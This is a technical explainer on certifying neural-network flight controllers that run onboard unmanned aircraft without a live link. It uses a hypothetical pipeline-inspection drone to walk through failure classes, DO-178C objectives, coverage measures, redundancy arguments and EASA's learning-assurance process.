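# Certifying Learned Control Policies That Run Onboard Without Cloud Oversight

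## A trained controller on board, and what certification asks of it

A learned control policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a vehicle or machine. A conventional autopilot does the same job with equations that an engineer chose and can explain. A learned policy instead uses thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the policy produced good commands. Certification is a regulator's finding, based on evidence supplied by the applicant, that a product meets its safety requirements. Aviation's detailed rules for this evidence assume that the designer can explain every part of the design.

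Certifying a learned policy is harder when it runs onboard with no live link. Nobody can then notice a bad command and override it, so either the evidence that the policy is safe must be complete before departure, or the machine must carry its own safeguards.

Take an uncrewed aircraft that inspects a pipeline in hilly country and must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. Twenty times a second its network reads the height above terrain, the vertical speed and the airspeed, and commands a climb or a descent. High up, a poor command wastes a little battery. Close to the 50-metre floor, the same command held for several seconds can put the aircraft into a hillside. (The aircraft and its numbers are hypothetical.)

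### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and reward. *AFE 87* (2020), an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute report by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other organisations, describes a cycle in which the policy receives the state of its environment and returns an action, which brings a reward and a new state. Developers commonly begin training in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. The policy is a function a_t = π_θ(o_t), where o_t is the observation at step t, a_t the command and θ the weights. Training searches for the θ that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

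A designer of the pipeline aircraft might award points for flying near the assigned height and deduct 100 points for any flight that goes below the floor. This deduction discourages such flights but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that flying close to the terrain earns five extra points per flight. Training then favours doing so whenever it takes the aircraft below the floor on fewer than one flight in twenty, since 0.05 × 100 = 5. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't reduce it to zero.

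Imitation trains the network on records of a human pilot or an older controller. Each record pairs an observation with the command the expert gave, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's commands and the expert's. The method is weak in closed loop, when the policy controls the aircraft and each command changes the next observation. If a small error takes the aircraft slightly lower than the expert ever flew, the records contain no example of what to do there, so the next command is less reliable and the errors can compound.

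With either method, somebody has to decide whether the weights will be fixed before the aircraft enters service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. A static model can go through assurance once before use, and again for each new version. An adapting model has no fixed version to examine, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA leaves to research. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute likewise expected the first uses in commercial aviation to have fixed weights. Its objections to learning in service include the loss of configuration control (the record of which version is flying) and the chance of "mis-learning". It would still let operators collect flight data, retrain on the ground and certify the result again. The pipeline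 aircraft has fixed weights in this sense.

Freezing the weights fixes the policy's function, but the conditions in which the aircraft flies still vary. The designer therefore declares an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the policy is meant to work. For the pipeline aircraft, these might be daylight, moderate wind, no snow on the ground and a working altimeter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the ODD among its "novel concepts" for data-driven AI. Some such boundary seems unavoidable, because US airworthiness standards require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions, and the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute points out that these can be infinite for a system of this kind. The institute also warns that inputs outside the range of the training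 data may cause unexpected responses, so declaring an ODD also requires a way to detect when the aircraft has left it.

### Why the network runs on board

Delay is one reason to run the controller on board. A radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to reach a geostationary satellite and return, so sending a sensor reading to a distant server and getting a command back takes nearly half a second, before any computing. At twenty commands a second, the aircraft would be acting on information about ten steps old. If it were descending at 5 metres per second, it would drop 2.4 metres in that time, which a designer could perhaps tolerate. Losing the link would be worse. If the last command was to descend and nothing replaced it, the aircraft would drop 50 metres in a ten-second dropout, the whole distance between the floor and the ground. Radio masts give shorter delays than satellites, but hills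 block their signals and many remote routes have no masts.

Demand for such flights is growing. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) names emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as fields that could change if drones routinely flew beyond their pilots' sight, as a proposed US rule called Part 108 would allow. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December. A drone flying beyond sight can still have a link to its pilot, but if that link drops, the pilot can't fall back on watching the drone directly.

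### Three kinds of oversight

Live oversight means that a person or a server watches the flight as it happens and can override the policy. An onboard monitor is a component of the aircraft that either leaves the policy in control or switches to a simpler backup controller. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues studied this arrangement for NASA in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020), with the automated landing of an electric aircraft as their case. Assurance before flight covers everything engineers finish beforehand, from checks on the training data to tests and proofs.

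Losing the link removes only live oversight, but existing safety cases rely on that oversight more than one might expect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that large aircraft systems are safe, lets an applicant count on the crew to correct a failure. The applicant must verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not require an estimate of how often crews fail to do this, because it does not consider such estimates feasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable, the analysis may assume that the crew corrects the failure. An applicant cannot make that assumption for an aircraft out of contact, so the monitor or the evidence gathered before flight must cover the risk the crew used to handle.

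A link that works most of the time changes little. Under the fail-safe principle in the same guidance, designers must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and must keep the result from being catastrophic. If that reasoning extends to radio links, as it seems to, an applicant with a very good link must still show what the aircraft does without one.

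If the aircraft records its flight, engineers can study the recording after landing and issue a corrected version of the controller. This slower form of supervision can't protect the flight in progress, but it does protect the next one.

EASA classifies AI by its relation to people. Level 1 AI assists a human, Level 2 AI works in a team with one, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation. A network that flies an aircraft nobody can reach neither assists a human nor works with one, so on a plain reading it belongs to Level 3. EASA's guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 to a later document.

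### The safety assessment

How much evidence a regulator wants depends on what could go wrong. Before looking at components, safety assessors identify the ways each aircraft function could be lost or could malfunction, which are called failure conditions. For the function "control height above terrain", these include sending no command and commanding a descent below the minimum allowed height.

The FAA sorts failure conditions for large aircraft into five classes and sets a tolerable frequency for each, averaged over the total flying hours of all aircraft of the type. Each class has a corresponding design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous development must be.

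| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
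| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from the certification of Concorde. As the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

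The number is therefore a share of a budget, and the FAA restricts its use. It applies to causes that are "statistically controllable", and meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Meeting it also does not make a single failure with a catastrophic result acceptable. Failures with a common cause count as one. This matters for learned policies because two computers running identical copies of a network protect the aircraft against the failure of one computer, but not against a mistake in the training, which both copies contain.

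The FAA also distinguishes a failure, in which a component stops functioning as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. If the pipeline network encounters snow for the first time and commands a dive, the cause is a development error, not a component failure, and the usual calculation doesn't include it. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute explains that safety assessments don't assign software a failure rate. They assume that development at the right DAL has made a dangerous design error sufficiently unlikely. If the development process cannot support that assumption for a network, a calculated total of 10⁻⁹ omits the probability of such an error, which nobody has estimated.

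These targets apply to large aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* defines the failure classes separately for small aircraft. For small drones, the FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing is normally classed as catastrophic, which requires DAL A. The levels differ because of who would get hurt, and small size alone does not justify a looser requirement. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ figure to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The class of the pipeline aircraft would depend heavily on its weight and on what lies beneath its route.

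### How the standards divide the work

The FAA accepts that testing every case is impossible or impractical for complex systems. It instead recognises development assurance, which consists of planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Several industry standards each cover some of these actions, and applicants may propose other methods.

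ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), is the top-level document and covers the aircraft and its systems. Its companion, ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the safety assessment. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute described how these documents fit together under the previous edition, ARP4754A. The 2023 revision incorporated known errata and industry comments, according to the European edition, EUROCAE's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), so the description should still broadly hold.

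The system process assigns each function a level based on its worst failure condition. Engineers then choose an architecture and assign a level to each piece of hardware or software in it. These levels can account for redundancy and other protection in the design, so a monitor can affect the level the network needs. Development then follows the software and hardware standards, which rely on the system process to supply checked requirements.

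On the pipeline aircraft, the system process would produce a requirement never to command a descent through 50 metres. DO-254 would cover the circuits that run the network, and DO-178C would cover the program that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The circuits and the program could both work correctly while bad weights made the aircraft dive into the hillside. In ordinary software, a chain of increasingly detailed requirements connects the 50-metre rule to the code. The FAA finds this chain broken in a trained network because the designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the weights.

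### What a piece of evidence can show

If the usual chain is broken, an applicant needs another way to explain the value of each test, proof or record as evidence. A working group of regulators and industry reduced the existing assurance objectives to three "Overarching Properties". *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) describes them but is not official guidance, and *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) restates them. Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the people concerned need, including safety. Correctness means that the product matches this description under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the description has no unacceptable impact.

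For a learned policy, these properties raise three questions. Does the evidence show that the policy does what its designers intended? Does it show that the policy does nothing else that is harmful? Or does it show that the rest of the aircraft prevents harm whatever the policy does? Daw and Holloway treat monitoring during operation as a matter of Innocuity, which would merge the last two questions. They are better kept separate because the claim that the aircraft prevents harm is about the monitor, the backup controller and the physics of the aircraft rather than the network, and it can be true even if the network is bad.

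Test flights at the assigned height give evidence of whether the pipeline aircraft's policy works as intended. A proof that no input within the ODD produces a descent faster than 5 metres per second rules out one kind of harmful command, but does not show whether the aircraft can follow a pipeline. A monitor that takes over at 70 metres gives the backup enough time to level off above the 50-metre floor, even if the network is useless.

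A project can establish one of these properties without fully demonstrating the others. Daw and Holloway cite a neural network that estimates the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. Innocuity is harder to separate from the other two for a height controller, because controlling height badly may itself cause harm. The airworthiness standards also require the equipment to perform its intended function, so preventing harm is not enough. A monitor that intervened on every descent would keep the aircraft above 50 metres but leave the pipeline uninspected.

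## Development evidence: DO-178C and where neural networks do not fit

Applicants seeking approval for airborne software normally follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards organisation, issued the first version in 1982, rewrote it in 1992 and updated it in 2011. DO-178C consists largely of objectives, and applicants may propose their own activities for meeting them. The document rarely explains why the objectives are sufficient, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the underlying argument in *Explicate ’78*, a report for the FAA. In their reading, software is acceptable if its high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and the executable program satisfies those high-level requirements. Many of the other objectives support confidence in these two claims.

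### From requirement to test

Suppose first that the pipeline aircraft has a hand-written height controller. The system engineers give the software team one requirement, which is never to command a descent through 50 metres. The team turns this into a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do: below 60 metres, the commanded vertical speed must not be negative. They then write a low-level requirement, which is detailed enough to code from directly: if the height is below 60 metres and the commanded vertical speed is below zero, set the command to zero. A programmer writes this as a single "if" statement, and a compiler translates it into executable code.

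At each step the team records trace data, which links the items in both directions. A reviewer can trace the 50-metre rule to the code that implements it, or trace a line of code to the requirement that justifies it. A line with no requirement needs an explanation.

Testers then write tests from the requirements. For this one, they would try heights just above and below 60 metres, and add robustness tests with abnormal inputs, such as a negative height. The team also has to show that the program works on the type of computer the aircraft will carry. Finally, engineers measure requirements coverage, which is whether every requirement has a test, and structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised.

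The number of objectives and the required coverage both rise with the DAL.

| DAL | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Everything for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | Everything for C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
| C | 62 | High-level and low-level requirements, every statement, and the data and control links between components |
| D | 26 | High-level requirements |
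| E | 0 | Nothing |

Half of the 26 objectives at DAL D concern development and verification, and the rest concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the regulator. DAL C adds 36, including the first objectives for low-level requirements, source code and structural coverage. According to Holloway and Graydon, DAL B adds three objectives on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability, and decision coverage. It also requires independence for twelve existing objectives, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must check it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes the two additions at DAL A as modified condition/decision coverage and a check that the compiled program corresponds to its source code.

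Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is easiest to understand from an example. A decision is an expression in the code that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the parts joined by "and" or "or". Suppose the monitor on the pipeline aircraft hands control to the backup controller if the height is below 70 metres (A) or the altimeter reports a fault (B). Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, use a decision of the same form, "A or B", for which three tests are enough:

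| Test | A: below 70 metres | B: altimeter fault | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | Yes |
| 3 | False | False | No |

Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage, because it runs the line that calls the backup. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 3 achieve. But a program missing the altimeter check would pass both tests. MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show this for A, because they differ only in A and have different outcomes, and tests 2 and 3 show it for B in the same way. If the altimeter check is missing, test 2 fails.

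MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues list two expressions with 36 or more conditions among some 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne computers. For 36 conditions, MC/DC might need 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests execute. Tests written from the code don't count, because their expected results tend to come from the code too. If the requirements-based tests don't execute a line, an engineer must find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the line may perform an unintended function.

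### A small network in the same chain

Now replace the hand-written controller with a network. It has three inputs (height, vertical speed and airspeed), two hidden layers of sixteen neurons each, and one output, the commanded vertical speed u. For an input x it computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), u = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Training sets the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and the constants b₁, b₂ and b₃. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The network has 353 weights, including the constants, and is tiny by present standards.

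The program that carries out this arithmetic, called the inference code, fits DO-178C well. Its low-level requirements might be to multiply each input by its weight, add the products and the constant, replace a negative result with zero, and repeat for the next neuron. A reviewer can check the source code against these requirements line by line, and testers can compare its results with a separate calculation. Each command takes 320 multiplications whatever the inputs are, which helps in setting a time limit, although processor timing has other complications. The memory requirement is also known, since the weights occupy 1,412 bytes at four bytes each.

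Configuration control also works in the usual way. The team can version and archive the weights file and check that the aircraft has loaded the right version. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) examines DO-178C for networks with fixed weights and concludes that developers can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the regulator at any DAL.

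Requirements tracing fails at the level of individual weights. Suppose one of the 256 weights between the hidden layers is −0.82. Unless its neuron is at zero, the weight affects the command whether the aircraft is climbing away from a hill or cruising over flat ground, and nobody can name the requirement it implements. In its study of the gaps in current standards, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute pointed out that engineers can extract a network's weights and connections, but that these do not describe the intended behaviour. Tracing from the network back to its requirements may therefore be impossible.

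The institute does see one analogy with ordinary practice, in that developers can often prune a network by removing the weights and neurons that contribute least to its output, much as programmers remove dead code. Pruning may remove over 90% of a network with little effect on performance. But unlike dead code, which never runs, a weight that contributes little on average might matter in a rare emergency.

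Reviewing the low-level requirements presents the same problem. An engineer can read "if the height is below 60 and the command is below zero, set the command to zero" and judge whether it is accurate and consistent with the other requirements, but cannot judge this by reading the network's 353 numbers. Engineers can run the network on test inputs instead, but this shows only how it behaves on those inputs.

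Third, developers lose the ability to find unintended functions through coverage. Suppose the hand-written controller contains a leftover line that adds a descent of 5 metres per second whenever the airspeed is between 31.0 and 31.2 metres per second. The testers try airspeeds of 20, 25, 30 and 35, and every test passes. Statement coverage shows that the line never ran, so an engineer investigates and removes it.

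A network can have almost the same fault without any such line. Let v be the airspeed, and let three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second compute

s(v) = ReLU(v − 31.0) − 2·ReLU(v − 31.1) + ReLU(v − 31.2).

This expression is zero up to 31.0, rises to 0.1 at 31.1, and is zero again from 31.2 upwards. With an output weight of −50, the peak adds a descent of 5 metres per second to whatever the rest of the network commands. As before, the four test airspeeds miss the spike. Training would be unlikely to produce such a neat spike, but if it did, the coverage report would not show it.

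This is because the inference code is a loop. A single test runs the loop for every neuron, so it executes every statement. Apart from the loop's own checks, the only decision in the code is whether a sum is negative. With 32 hidden neurons, some sums will usually be negative and others positive, so one test produces both outcomes. If it doesn't, a second test probably will. Since the decision has only one condition, these tests also satisfy MC/DC. One or two inputs can therefore achieve the structural coverage required at DAL A, and they would usually be enough even if the controller's weights were random.

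Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment with a larger network in which one randomly chosen input achieved complete code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so coverage does not distinguish good test sets from poor ones.

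Researchers have proposed measures for the network itself, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. In the airspeed example, this measure would flag the second-layer neuron, because none of the four tests gives it an output above zero. If the same spike were spread over neurons that also have other functions, the measure could miss it. It is also unclear how much neuron coverage each DAL should require.

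### Where to put the weights

An applicant who wants to use DO-178C anyway must decide how to classify the weights. One possible category is parameter data, meaning files that change what a program does without changing its executable code. A typical example is a table of speed limits for different aircraft models. Weights seem to fit, since loading a new weights file changes the controller but not the inference code.

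Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected this category because DO-178C requires the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from a parameter file. An engineer can check a table of speed limits one entry at a time, since each entry has its own meaning. The weights of a network act together, so they can't be checked this way, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

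They proposed instead to treat the trained model as a design description. The idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, in which engineers build an executable model of a function and then write or generate code from it. In one of its examples, the system engineers supply the model. In the Munich proposal, these engineers also train the network and give it to the software team as low-level requirements. The written requirements that guided the training serve as the high-level requirements. Since the trained model consists of simple arithmetic, a programmer can code from it directly, perhaps with extra text to specify the mathematical library.

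At DAL D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. Nobody has to trace or review a neural network's weights, or measure how well the tests cover them. On this basis, Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network can meet every DAL D objective.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether the 353 numbers are classed as a design or as parameter data. They pass as a design, but DO-178C requires parameter data to be correct and complete even at DAL D, and they would fail that requirement. An ordinary DAL D program gets the same leniency as the design classification gives here, since nobody has to check its low-level requirements either. In both cases the regulator relies on tests against the high-level requirements and on the limited harm a failure could do.

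### The runway-sign classifier

The Munich group tried the method on a hypothetical system that reads runway and taxiway signs through an onboard camera. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe three versions. The first reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them, and is DAL D. The second warns the crew and can brake the aircraft if it is about to pass a "do not enter" sign, which makes it DAL C. The third gives the sign's content and position to an autopilot that taxis the aircraft, and is DAL B or A.

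For the DAL D version, the developers used YOLOv2, a standard object-detection network, and required it to find more than 95% of the signs in images of 128 by 128 pixels. They generated about 1,000 labelled images at four airports in a flight simulator and kept 500 for the final dataset. They trained the network on 55% of these, used 15% to compare training settings, and tested it on the other 30%. They also added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the real and simulated test images combined.

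The group set aside two DAL D objectives for development and verification that did not apply, leaving eleven. Peer review and tests on an ordinary PC covered most of them. The group left out software architecture, program loading and tests on aircraft hardware, reasoning that using a neural network does not affect them. It judged that the DAL D version could meet all the objectives.

The 99% test result is weaker evidence than it appears. At first the network did worse on the test images than on those used for tuning, so the developers repeatedly studied its failures, corrected the data and retrained it. The test images therefore helped shape the network and were no longer an independent check on it. The score also divides correct detections by the number of signs present, so false detections in normal images don't lower it.

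More seriously, the study counts the training images as part of the high-level requirements. Reviewers checked them for accuracy and consistency, as they would check written requirements. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute had already argued that a training set cannot adequately replace a specification, because it may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs the system will meet. The institute also noted that input changes too slight for people to see can make a network give wrong answers. A reviewer may therefore approve an image without noticing the feature the network learns from.

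For the DAL C version, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) added a second network, Faster R-CNN. It differed from the first in structure, programming language and developer, and its training images came from a different simulator. A monitor compares the two outputs. It passes on the first network's output if both networks output the same class of sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the group set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time.

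The argument is that an error in one network will show up as a disagreement, so each network needs only DAL D while the whole system reaches DAL C. The study examined 23 objectives beyond those for DAL D:

| How the study handled the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Peer review of the written requirements |
| Tested on the trained model instead of the final program | 4 | The program complies with its low-level requirements |
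| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 4 | Statement coverage |
| Not carried out | 1 | Analysis of the data and control links between components |

The text of the study lists five objectives as justified by the architecture, but its detailed analysis supports only four: statement coverage, identifying low-level requirements that have no parent, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, and covering the low-level requirements with tests. The weights prevent these objectives from being met directly. Redundancy let the group claim them without learning more about either network's weights, which is reasonable if the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

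The study gives little evidence on that point. It reports how closely the two boxes overlap, but not how often both networks are wrong together. Both sets of images came from simulators, so both networks may fail in the same ways at real airports. The networks also share data requirements, which specify distances of only 10 to 16 metres. The system requirements, which the group carried over from the DAL D study, call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away (a figure chosen arbitrarily). If the developers supplied only the data listed in the data requirements, neither network would learn from signs more than 16 metres away.

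A height controller would be harder to protect in this way. When the sign reader's output is invalid, the crew can look out of the window. An aircraft out of contact still needs a command, so it would need a backup controller as well as a second network. If the two networks disagreed on 5% of commands, a controller issuing twenty commands a second would lose one every second on average. Some disagreements would not be errors, because one network might command an early, gentle climb and the other a late, steep one, and both climbs could clear the hill.

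Regulators may also object to lowering each network's level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA grants no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. The Munich argument relies on redundancy instead, so this rule might not apply to it.

### Why DAL A and B remain closed

DAL D is easier to meet because the evidence it requires is almost entirely about what the software does, not how it works inside. The applicant writes high-level requirements, tests the program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and keeps good records. An applicant can do all of this for a neural network. The FAA has already agreed to a method of compliance for one DAL D network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The pipeline aircraft could follow the same route if its safety assessment puts it at DAL D.

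At the higher levels, DO-178C requires more evidence about the software's internals. An applicant could achieve decision coverage and MC/DC for a network with almost no effort, but they would add almost no information. Independent review of the low-level requirements would also add little, because a second engineer can learn no more from reading 353 numbers than the first. Redundancy could help again, but the Munich group left its autonomous version, the one most like the pipeline aircraft, to future work.

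According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept DAL A or B items that contain machine learning. The committee writing ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning, likewise limited its planned first edition to DAL C and D because its members could not agree on guidance for DAL A and B.

### What DO-178C still governs

DO-178C, the 2011 update of a 1992 text, requires tracing and structural coverage, which both assume that people wrote the program's behaviour into the code. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared current aviation standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the review found that the standards were not designed for specifications that consist of data, and that conventional verification is poor at predicting and detecting the unexpected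 behaviour of trained models. They also report that both the FAA and EASA accept these concerns.

DO-178C's lack of stated reasons makes substitute evidence harder to design. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation of why a group of objectives should be enough. An applicant who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements must therefore work out what the tracing was supposed to achieve, then persuade the regulator that other evidence achieves it.

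But the people who documented these gaps did not recommend abandoning DO-178C. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute calls the current guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. The draft of ARP6983 adds a separate process for data and training. The finished model then goes through DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware, and the draft leaves both standards unchanged.

This division seems right, because many of the faults that could make a learned policy crash an aircraft are ordinary software faults. The inference code might read the weights in the wrong order, or use a height in feet where the network expects metres. A technician might load last year's weights. The program might deliver its command late. Reviews, tests on the target computer and configuration control can catch all of these, regardless of the weights' values.

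DO-178C matters even more for the parts that protect the aircraft from the network. The institute notes that developers can build the monitor and the backup controller to existing standards. Both can be ordinary programs with requirements an engineer can read and trace. MC/DC is also informative for these parts. In the monitor that detects low height or an altimeter fault, the second of the three tests would expose a missing altimeter check. The claim of obsolescence is therefore largely correct for the weights but wrong for the software around them.

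Even for the monitor, though, DO-178C takes the system requirements as given. If the engineers set the takeover height at 52 metres instead of 70, the monitor could meet all 71 objectives for DAL A and still leave the backup controller too little height to level off.

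## Training evidence: learning assurance and its first applications

DO-178C gives engineers no way to judge a network's weights, so regulators have turned to the data and training that produced them. EASA calls this kind of evidence learning assurance. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote in full, applies development assurance to errors in the learning process. The trained model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must generalise, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs as on those it learned from, and be robust, meaning that small disturbances to its inputs don't cause large changes in its outputs.

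### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code running down the left side and the tests that check each step running up the right. Learning assurance uses two Vs side by side, forming a W. In the first V, the team decides what the network must do, prepares data, trains the network and verifies it on ground computers. In the second, the team turns the network into airborne software or hardware and verifies it again on the aircraft's computer.

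Suppose the pipeline team trains its 353-weight network by imitation, using records of a human pilot's flights. This is supervised learning, because each recorded observation comes with the command the network should learn to give. EASA's guidance focuses on this type of training.

The team starts with requirements and a description of the operating conditions. EASA uses two such descriptions (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). The operational domain covers the whole system, while the ODD covers the learned component in finer detail, including the range and distribution of each parameter. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the system-level description.) On the pipeline aircraft, "no snow on the ground" belongs to the operational domain. The network has no input for snow, only a height reading that snow might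 distort, so the ODD has to express the limit differently, perhaps as an altimeter error of no more than 2 metres.

Werner and colleagues point out that EASA requires this translation but doesn't tell developers how to do it. They propose a set of tables and try them on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. Their ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use, which gives a reviewer more to check but doesn't make the ODD correct.

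The next step is data management. The team collects flight records, checks them and, like the Munich group, divides them into sets for training, for comparing settings and for the final test. The data must also cover the ODD. Suppose the ODD runs from 50 to 300 metres in height, from −5 to 5 metres per second in vertical speed and from 20 to 35 metres per second in airspeed. Dividing these ranges into ten, ten and six bands gives 600 combinations. A careful pilot who stays near the assigned height might record thousands of samples in each of fifty combinations but none in the most important one, a fast descent just above 50 metres. The team would have to fly or simulate such cases deliberately.

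During training, the team records enough to reconstruct how it produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the final weights. If the network later behaves strangely, engineers can look for the cause in a particular batch of data or a changed setting. An applicant who wants credit for the training process must also qualify the training tools, which means showing that they work as intended. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on those tools as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed, trained model.

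The team then verifies the trained model on the test set. This can find faults that code coverage misses, such as the spike described in the previous section, which added a descent of 5 metres per second at airspeeds between 31.0 and 31.2. If the test set has 1,000 records spread evenly over the airspeed range, about 13 of them fall inside the spike, and a tester who looks at the largest errors should find it. A fault that appeared only when height, vertical speed and airspeed all fell within equally narrow ranges would be much harder to catch, because an evenly spread test set would need about 420,000 records to contain one such case on average.

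Implementation starts the second V. The version that flies may differ from the one the team trained, because the onboard computer has less memory and different arithmetic. If the team stores each of the 353 weights in one byte over a range from −2 to 2, rounding changes each weight by up to 0.008, and these small errors can add up.

The last step is to verify the network on the target computer. Testing the software and hardware separately can't show that the onboard network still matches the trained one, so the team has to compare the two networks after integration. It can run the test set through the onboard computer, compare the commands with the original model's, and then check the aircraft against its system requirements. If the team later replaces the computer, it must analyse which objectives need new evidence.

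### The machine-learning constituent and its objectives

Learning assurance applies to a unit called a machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft industry standard, defines it as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. The constituent can contain several pieces of hardware and software or be part of one. On the pipeline aircraft, it would include the network, the code that filters and scales the sensor readings, and the code that turns the output into a command, but not the altimeter or the monitor. This boundary is useful because an error in the scaling code can make the network's commands wrong even if every weight is right.

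EASA gives its objectives short codes. The examples below draw on accounts by Bezzecchi and colleagues and by Werner and colleagues. The figures for the pipeline aircraft are hypothetical.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operational domain | "No snow" becomes a 2-metre limit on altimeter error |
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data and verify the data against them | Each recorded command matches the reading the pilot was responding to |
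| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and check the model on independent data | 95% of commands are within 0.5 metres per second of the pilot's |
| LM-04 | Put a numerical bound on generalisation | Average error in service exceeds that in training by at most 0.1 metres per second |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model | One-byte weights change no command by more than 0.05 metres per second |

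To check robustness, a tester might shift every height reading by 1 metre and require the command to change by no more than 0.2 metres per second. The applicant also has to consider adverse and abnormal conditions, such as a sensor that freezes.
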